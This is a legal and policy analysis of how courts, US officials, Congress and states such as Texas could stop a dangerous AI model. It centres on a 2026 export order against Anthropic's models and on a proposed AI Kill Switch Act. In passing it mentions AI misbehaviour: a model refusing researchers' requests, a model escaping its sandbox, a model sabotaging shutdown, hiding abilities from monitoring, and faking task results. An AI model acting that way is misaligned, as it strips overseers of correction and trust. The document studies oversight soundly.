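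A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case. Customers could make their own argument, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Training is the hardest part to defend as speech because people outside the company may never see anything it produces.

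The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of 17 January 2025 is probably the best guide to how judges would treat an order against a public model. Congress had banned the app from American app stores and hosting services unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it, and the Court upheld the law without dissent. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but applied a fairly lenient test, because Congress was worried about China collecting data on 170 million American users rather than about any particular opinion. Under this test, a law must serve an important government purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

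An order based on a model's hacking ability would fit this reasoning well. Taking the whole model offline would be harder to justify if a filter would be enough, which is roughly what happened with Fable. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow. It was reviewing a public statute that Congress had debated and that applied to a company under a foreign adversary's control, whereas Lutnick's letter was sent to an American company and had no such statute behind it.

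### The right to an answer

An objection based on fair procedure is more modest than one based on free speech, but perhaps more useful. The leading case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. On the advice of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the government should first have told Ralls what it was going to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to reply.

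The court gave Ralls more procedural protection but did not let it keep the wind farms, because Congress had barred judges from reviewing the President's judgement of the security risk. The company later sold the projects.

In June Anthropic had a few hours of phone calls and then a letter that did not mention the jailbreak. It could have argued that Ralls, a foreign-owned company, had been entitled to more than that. The government would reply that the matter was urgent. Judges let officials act first and hear objections later when a delay would defeat the purpose, as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before the government froze it. That argument is more convincing for a model that is already attacking other computers than for a jailbreak that a company has offered to discuss, though officials could say that hackers might use the jailbreak in the meantime.

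### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March 2026. It won in California and lost in Washington.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the military procurement statute on 26 March, along with Trump's order to federal agencies. The government appealed a week later, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the Washington court. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's whole rationale as a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

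The main risk cited in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. The company explained that the Pentagon tests each model before installing it, and that Anthropic can't access the model afterward. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Citing *Ralls*, Lin concluded that officials could have cleared up this misunderstanding by giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

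She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the memorandum included complaints about its hostility in the press. Officials also did not behave as though they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply the military. After the designation, a senior official told the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

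Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but not when the evidence contradicts its stated reason. She distinguished an earlier case in which an appeals court had upheld another of Trump's orders despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. That order contained no retaliatory language and had a plausible security purpose. A government that wants to stop an AI project therefore has a much better chance in court if its officials don't post retaliatory remarks on social media.

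Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal this ruling too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported that Lin's permanent injunction was still in place in the autumn and that there had been no further action in the case.

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one.

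The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The military procurement statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority decided a supplier could be a risk under the Act without intending harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought courts should resolve ambiguities in the Act in the government's favour because national security was involved. The dissenting judge would have required malice under both statutes.

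But the two courts also read some of the same facts differently. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which the Washington majority treated as evidence that it might fail soldiers too. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, that Anthropic had helped fix the problem, and that nothing suggested the agency was unhappy with the result. She thought Hegseth was punishing speech, while the majority thought he was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon had skipped the notice that the 2018 Act requires, but the majority called this a harmless error, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

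According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government only had to win once, because the Pentagon can still make its contractors remove Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work despite the injunction in California.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "validate a sham process" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*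 that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Washington ruling helps a government that wants to shut down a model, but less than it first appears to. The Pentagon was choosing what to buy, and judges give any customer a lot of freedom to do that. Even Thayer (2026), who thought in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin had given the Pentagon too little deference, based his argument on what the military can demand from a supplier it depends on. A shutdown order would also restrict what the company may do for everyone else.

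### Clear words from Congress

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington over the June order. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's claim that losing Fable had done "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. The company asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its main legal argument, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), was that Congress had never given the government this power.

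Legion could have drawn on the major questions doctrine, which requires an official who claims a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress, rather than a vague or old phrase. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 against a federal plan to move power stations away from coal, and in 2023 against President Biden's cancellation of student debt.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine in an emergency powers case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had imposed tariffs under a phrase in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that lets the President "regulate" imports. Six justices held that this power does not include tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that no previous President had used the Act for tariffs in the half-century since it passed. Only two of the other five justices joined the part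 of his opinion that relied on the doctrine. The remaining three thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

The June order had some of the same weaknesses. Commerce was using its interim-controls power for the first time, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) observed that it was applying laws on transferring technology to the mere use of it. The government could reply that taking two of one company's models offline for a few weeks is not a question of vast significance, and that tariffs, unlike the order, are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. Restricting foreign access to a dangerous technology is also closer to what Congress had in mind in 2018. A permanent licensing system for every frontier model would be much more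 vulnerable if it relied on the same statute.

A challenger also has fewer legal grounds for contesting an export order than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Lin set aside the designation partly because it was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard in the general law on reviewing agency decisions. Congress exempted the 2018 export control law from that kind of review, so a company or its customers would have to show that the order violated the Constitution or was entirely outside the official's powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" because it rarely succeeds, and Lin rejected Anthropic's claim of that type.

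Judges rarely overrule officials on whether a danger is real, unless the officials undermine their own account, as they did in San Francisco. Judges are more willing to decide for themselves what a statute means, especially since 2024, when the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. This distinction helps reconcile two views of how a shutdown order would fare in court. One view is that the order would stand because judges defer on national security, and its supporters can cite the TikTok ruling and the D.C. Circuit. Others think the tariff and student debt rulings show that judges now demand clear authorization from Congress, and that an order would fail without it.

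On that basis, a court would probably uphold an order that bars foreigners from accessing model weights. The June order would have been a close case. The text of the regulations favoured Legion, but any appeal would have gone to the D.C. Circuit, where two judges have since read an ambiguous security statute in the government's favour. An order to stop the Ohio training run would probably fail in the end, unless Congress passes a law first or the danger is so obvious that no judge wants to be responsible for letting the run continue.

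### Eighteen days

No court appears to have ruled on the June order while it was in force. Legion sued on the order's eleventh day, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims. Legion might have tried to continue, since Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, but a judge could easily have ruled that the dispute was over.

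Anthropic was the obvious company to bring a lawsuit, but it negotiated instead. While Legion's case was pending, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for its work on a solution. Companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials whose permission they need to reopen.

Even a fast court would have struggled to rule in time. Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after the suit was filed, and the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to decide whether to suspend the other designation. The Supreme Court issued its final ruling in the steel case 55 days after Truman's order, which is extraordinarily quick for that court. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but few would want to order a model switched back on that quickly while officials were warning of foreign spies.

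The government can therefore get a shutdown of two or three weeks on weak legal grounds, provided the company obeys. That was long enough for Anthropic to train a new classifier, but it is a short time to find out why a model has started to escape from its sandbox. A company that expected to win in court could wait for the shutdown to end. Under some statutes, such as the Atomic Energy Act, the government must persuade a judge before it can stop anything.

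### A ban that nobody enforced

Judges can undo a shutdown, but they would find it very hard to make a President carry one out. The ban on TikTok took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. The app was unavailable in the United States for about half a day and came back after Trump, who was about to take office, promised to protect the companies that carried it. On 20 January he told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days.

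The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump never certified this. He kept renewing his instruction not to enforce the law until January 2026, when ByteDance handed the American app to a joint venture in which it kept just under a fifth of the shares. An app that Congress had voted to ban as a threat to national security stayed in use for a year after the Supreme Court upheld the ban. Courts almost never order the executive to bring a case, and hardly anyone could show the personal harm needed to sue.

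A President could treat an AI shutdown law the same way, especially if his own agencies were using the model. But companies might still hesitate to host or distribute it. Apple and Google, which faced possible penalties of $5,000 per user, kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 2025, when the Attorney General assured them in writing that they would not be prosecuted. A later administration might not honor such a promise, and it would normally have five years to sue.

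## Who decides inside the US executive branch

Judges will seldom rule on a short shutdown before it ends, so whether one happens depends mostly on the President and the people who work for him. They have different powers and often disagree. *Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison, offers a way to study such decisions. It explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 three times, each time starting from a different idea of what a government is.

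In the rational actor explanation, a government behaves like one person who compares the options and picks the one that best serves their goals. On this view, the United States blockaded Cuba because a blockade was firmer than a protest and less likely to start a war than an air strike. In the organisational explanation, a government is a collection of bodies that mostly do what they already know how to do. Although the Soviet missiles in Cuba were meant to be secret, crews laid out the sites in the same pattern they used at home and did little to hide them, so American analysts could recognise the sites from the air. In the bargaining explanation, the outcome depends on officials who have different jobs and ambitions and push for different things. President Kennedy's generals wanted to bomb the sites, while his brother Robert and his defence secretary argued for the blockade. A slightly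 different group of advisers might have produced an air strike.

### Three explanations of the June order

Treating the US government as a single actor only partly explains the order against Anthropic. The United States wants to keep powerful hacking tools away from hostile states, and a single actor with that goal could reasonably have issued the order. Officials learned that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, the company would not withdraw the model, and a few weeks offline would do far less harm than an attack on the power grid. But such an actor would hardly have cut off allied governments that were supposed to be strengthening their defences with the same models. It would also be odd for one actor to disclaim any licensing of models on 2 June and impose a licence on 12 June. Amazon's report, which arrived between those dates, was a good reason to reconsider Fable, but it doesn't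 explain the choice of such an ill-suited tool.

The way the government is organised helps explain why it used an export-control letter. No federal body is responsible for recalling dangerous AI models, but BIS is responsible for restricting exports and had a type of letter it could send in an afternoon. The order to Anthropic was about foreigners because BIS writes rules about foreigners, even though an American could exploit a jailbreak just as easily. Routine doesn't explain why BIS acted at all, however. The order was so unlike its ordinary letters that somebody must have wanted it enough to depart from the routine.

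Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* gives some idea of who decided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doesn't oversee AI testing, but Amazon took its concerns to him, and one source said the private sector trusted him. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had not usually handled AI policy, but she was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour, partly because he didn't have a firm grasp of his department's jurisdiction, but his letter to Anthropic restored his standing. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official told Axios. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had shown too little urgency.

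On this account, a Treasury Secretary who was worried about a model found a Commerce Secretary who had the power to stop it and perhaps something to gain from using that power. The account is plausible, but it relies on unnamed officials who had an interest in who looked important. It may also exaggerate the differences between the two secretaries. About half a dozen senior officials pressed Anthropic's chief executive on 12 June, and they all seem to have wanted the same thing. Bargaining therefore explains why the order came from Lutnick better than it explains why there was an order.

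### Four roles behind "the government"

When a newspaper reports that "the government" stopped a model, "the government" can mean people in four roles. One official has the legal power to act and signs the order. Someone else supplies the evidence that the model is dangerous, and others persuade the official to sign. There may also be a veto player, a person or body whose refusal alone can prevent or undo the decision.

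In June Lutnick signed the order. Amazon's researchers supplied the evidence, and the National Security Agency (NSA) examined it. Bessent was probably the most important persuader. Trump could have vetoed the order, since he can overrule or dismiss any member of his cabinet. He let Lutnick stand next to him at a G7 press conference the following week, so he evidently had no serious objection. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally help review new export controls, but BIS skipped the review, so they had no formal chance to object. The order therefore faced fewer possible vetoes than an ordinary rule about computer chips.

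Agencies that supply the evidence can influence the decision. In June, CAISI's testers reportedly praised Fable's safeguards, while a White House official cited the NSA's review as a reason for concern. Officials who receive differing assessments can choose the one that suits them, but if only one agency does the testing, they will hear only its view.

The table shows who could play which role in June 2026. It draws on Axios's account and on *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

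| Office | Official in June 2026 | Role in a decision to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| President | Donald Trump | Can veto almost anything the others do; holds emergency powers himself |
| White House chief of staff | Susie Wiles | Persuades; reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach to testing |
| Vice President | JD Vance | Persuades; has no formal task |
| Commerce Department | Howard Lutnick | Holds legal power over exports, through BIS; supplies evidence, through CAISI |
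| Treasury Department | Scott Bessent | Persuades; runs sanctions, which he did not use in June |
| National Security Agency | Joshua Rudd | Supplies evidence; decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Sean Cairncross | Persuades; reportedly led the drafting of the June executive order |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios | Persuades; other offices consult him on testing |
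| Department of War | Pete Hegseth | Holds legal power to exclude a supplier from military work |

The people and agencies in this table change often, so a version from June would soon have been out of date. Horizon noted that the Treasury had hardly been involved in AI policy six months earlier, and that few observers would have predicted its new role. David Sacks had already left his job as Trump's chief AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped the administration's AI policy with him, planned to leave by the end of the month. The cybersecurity agency CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year. In November the White House replaced Cairncross.

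The National Security Council exists to settle disputes of this kind between departments, but the June executive order gave it no task, and Marco Rubio was both acting national security adviser and Secretary of State. Without a regular forum where every department is represented, a decision probably depends more on who has the President's confidence at the time.

### How Trump came to sign Executive Order 14409

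The best-documented example of this bargaining is Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing scheme on 2 June. It began with Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April. Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks that same day. By May, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, three camps were in what people involved called a "knife fight". The Commerce Department was building testing partnerships with companies through CAISI. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release. Aides close to the industry argued that any regulation would make the United States lose its lead.

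On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later its staff had to remove the announcement from its website, and nobody told them why. Cairncross's office proposed a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating if they had to give their models to intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon.

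Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers as part of their work, so they know better than a standards office what a hacking model could do. But for the same reason, an agency that finds a model unusually good at breaking into foreign networks may prefer to use it rather than stop it.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks called him (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The draft asked companies to let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release, and the callers argued that this would slow American developers in their race with China. Trump said he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the limit to 30 days.

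The callers won less than it first appeared. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) found that the core of the draft, including classified government review of frontier models, had survived. Although sixty days matter a lot to a company that releases a new model every few months, they make much less difference to the government's power over a dangerous model, because the scheme was voluntary and Trump gave no office new power to stop a release.

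Commerce lost more than the industry did. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the signed order published in the Federal Register, has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on testing and lets the NSA's director decide which models the scheme covers. The leading agencies only have to consult Commerce, through CAISI's parent agency, and the order does not mention CAISI. The Next Web had reported that the draft would give CAISI a formal mandate. If so, CAISI lost that mandate shortly before the signing, although Buntz calls the two versions near-identical.

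*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the administration's new caution mainly to events, including the arrival of Mythos and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. This rational actor explanation accounts well for why Trump signed any order after a year of opposing such rules. It doesn't explain why he found the order unacceptable on 21 May and acceptable on 2 June, since the danger from Mythos was the same on both days. The organisational explanation fits some of the details, such as CISA's task of protecting civilian networks, which it already did. It doesn't fit the Treasury's leading role well, because the work was largely new to the department. Bessent's personal standing explains that role better.

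Bargaining explains more here than in the June shutdown, and the evidence is firmer because Trump publicly cancelled the ceremony and the signed text shows which departments gained.

### A licence by another name

Under a clause in Trump's order, the section on testing AI models does not authorise any mandatory licensing. Lutnick did not breach this clause when he imposed a licence ten days later, because it covers only that section. In a later section, Trump left every department's existing legal powers intact, including Lutnick's power over exports. Anthropic couldn't have relied on the clause even if Lutnick had ignored it, because Trump also included the usual provision that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. The clause's practical effect is to stop officials from claiming that this particular order lets them license models.

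Trump also did not specify what happens to a company that declines to take part, which Arnold & Porter thought could leave agencies room to create incentives. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Trump provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse it was to run.

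Trump's order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, though the period is often described as coming before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* observes that the order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners may have the model to themselves. A developer and the government could agree never to release it more widely. The public would then lose access to the model, or never get it, without a shutdown order.

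The agencies finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the rules but that officials had largely left out developers of open-source models. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the rules. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered.

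Critics call the result licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, cites the June order, OpenAI's limited release two weeks later, and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it worries about abuse, arguing that under secret rules an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and refuse it to the Democrats.

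*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, made the more practical complaint that nobody, including the officials granting licences, knew what a company had to do to get one.

The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But in the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that the administration had begun to dictate who could have the newest models. One of them said that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the White House launched in July, would put the administration in charge of approving which companies got access.

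The official's statement accurately describes Trump's order, but it is hard to reconcile with what happened to GPT-5.6. A company that waits for government approval before launching is treating that approval as necessary. Even "licensing" may be too generous a word, because a licensing office normally publishes its requirements and issues decisions that applicants can appeal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Under this system, an administration can hold back a model by not answering, which leaves no signed decision to challenge in court and no official who clearly made it.

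### The executives who call

Company executives influenced both main decisions. Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he cancelled the signing in May, and Andy Jassy of Amazon spoke to Bessent the day before the June order. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, advise Trump on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report. In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that nearly matched Fable, Sacks warned publicly that slowing American companies down was "how you lose the AI race".

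These people hold no legal power over AI models, and none of them can veto an order. Officials can also disregard what an executive tells them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had three calls with senior officials on 12 June, and they still took his company's models offline.

But the decisions are hard to understand without the executives. Trump would probably have signed the 90-day version if not for the calls in May. Jassy's effect on the outcome in June is less clear, because the NSA was reportedly pushing for export controls before Amazon found anything. He probably changed the timing, and he gave officials a concrete finding to act on. Executives therefore belong among the people who supply evidence and persuade, even though they don't work for the government.

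Some of the claims executives make to officials are easier to check than others. Amazon had a technical finding that other experts could repeat, and it had invested billions in the company it was reporting. Musk and Zuckerberg made a prediction about competition with China that nobody could test quickly, and each ran a company that the draft order might have affected. An official would have had good reason to give Amazon's warning more weight.

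Just Security goes further and argues that the executive order makes the leading companies partners in government. Trump told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other outside group. Large developers can then help write rules that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. The argument is persuasive about the voluntary scheme, in which a developer has a veto because it can refuse to hand over its model. But the developer loses that veto once officials have a binding power they are willing to use, as happened to Anthropic in June.

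### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess both, and an independent committee of its board will receive the reports.

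In the accord, the companies promised to prevent their models from hacking or gaining access to systems unexpectedly, which was the problem at Hugging Face in July. Trump's June order largely ignored that danger and focused on what hackers can do with a model.

The accord gives the government no part in the decision. If an auditor found that a company was losing control of a model, the finding would go to the company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described it as self-policing. The signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

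On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of that month. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

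### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He leads it with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, and its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around 1 February 2027.

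The Force appears to have no power to order anything. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites a Wall Street Journal account of the Force's charter. Members are to review the risks and how companies report incidents, and recommend how the government could respond better "under existing authorities". Ferguson can investigate companies for deceiving consumers, and Michael has influence over what the Pentagon buys, but both were already true before October. The Commerce Secretary, whose department is the only one to have forced a frontier model offline, is not among the four leaders.

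Clayton may still sway the President, to whom he reports directly. He also oversees the intelligence agencies, so his appointment moves AI policy in the direction Cairncross's office wanted in May. But he is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in technology, and he became intelligence chief only in August, so he will depend heavily on whoever supplies his evidence.

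Clayton's public remarks suggest that he would be slow to recommend a shutdown. In a CNBC interview on 30 September, relayed by Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he called super intelligence "a national security issue" and rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that backing away while other countries continued would not be a sound strategy. He treats national security mainly as a reason to keep building, although officials cited it in June as a reason to take a model offline.

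Clayton compared his approach to aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety together. The comparison is compatible with stopping a particular model, because aviation regulators sometimes ground one type of aircraft while the rest keep flying. But Clayton has no statute like the one that lets those regulators ground aircraft.

On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with him. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force will protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Prosecutors already know how to handle these dangers of misuse and theft. A developer that loses control of its own model would fit poorly into that list, unless it had also broken the law.

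If Clayton became convinced in December 2026 that a developer was losing control of a model, he could brief Trump and Wiles that evening and call the company's chief executive to remind him of the accord. If the company refused to stop, he would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary to send another letter about exports, or Trump to try one of the President's emergency powers.

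## Congress, the states and proposals to assign the power

Congress has not given Clayton or anyone else in Washington a power written specifically for stopping a dangerous AI model. It could do so, and until it does, any attempt by the President to stop one will be harder to defend in court. Congressional committees can demand documents and question executives under oath, which may embarrass a company into stopping a project, but they cannot order it to stop.

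States have some powers that the federal government lacks. They issue pollution permits and oversee much of the electricity supply, and in 2026 the governor of Texas used these powers to delay hundreds of data centres without an AI law.

### How Texas held up its data centres

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, to audit every data centre waiting for a connection. Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, and data centres accounted for about 90% of that. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) quotes his warning that such growth "could endanger the reliability and stability of the Texas electric grid". He also complained that some data centres had not answered a state survey on water and power use.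 He was concerned about the grid and the people living nearby, not about what an AI model might do.

The same day, ERCOT suspended its first group study of large new users and stopped letting big data centres and cryptocurrency mines switch on. This broke a deadline in its own rules, and it did not ask the regulator to excuse the missed deadline until a week after Abbott's letter, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The governor's letter had already stopped the projects, but when the regulator met on 14 August it had still not decided whether ERCOT could set its own rules aside.

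In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency was issuing them again by 16 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX got one for a $24 billion project. But National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign as of 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections.

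A state could delay a developer's next training run by keeping a new data centre off the grid, but this would be a poor way to stop a model that is already dangerous. When Texas paused new connections, data centres that were already running kept their power. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and a site that generates all its own electricity may not need ERCOT's approval, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A 2025 state law provides for cutting power to certain large users, but only in a grid emergency, and some of those users have backup generators that could keep the chips running.

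Abbott's pause also affected everyone in the queue, including cryptocurrency miners. A governor who wanted to stop one AI laboratory would need a reason to single it out, and electricity regulators lack the expertise to evaluate AI models. Even so, Texas may soon use this method again. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators write stricter rules.

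### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The details here come from a draft dated 13 July, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers the system to outsiders, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. It would therefore not cover the Ohio company that trains a model only for its own research.

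On a literal reading of the revenue test, the bill would not have covered Fable until 2027, because Anthropic released it in June 2026 and it earned nothing in 2025. A court might avoid this result by counting all of a company's models together. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also fix it when updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires every year.

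Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill doesn't mention training, so a developer could argue that it may keep building its next model while obeying a shutdown order.

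The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The bill also covers loss of control, which it defines loosely as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

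These conditions are too strict for some dangers and too lax for others. Officials could not act on alarming test results alone, because an incident must already have happened. But a coding assistant that fakes results to make its work look finished could count as loss of control, since it is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended and the bill sets no minimum harm for that category. The developer's main protection would be the rule that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

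The Secretary would act through the cybersecurity agency CISA and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would check its compliance by audit or inspection.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the court that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no limit on how long an order can last.

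Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. The largest developers could hold out for longer, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene. Lutnick threatened criminal penalties in his letter to Anthropic, but the bill contains none.

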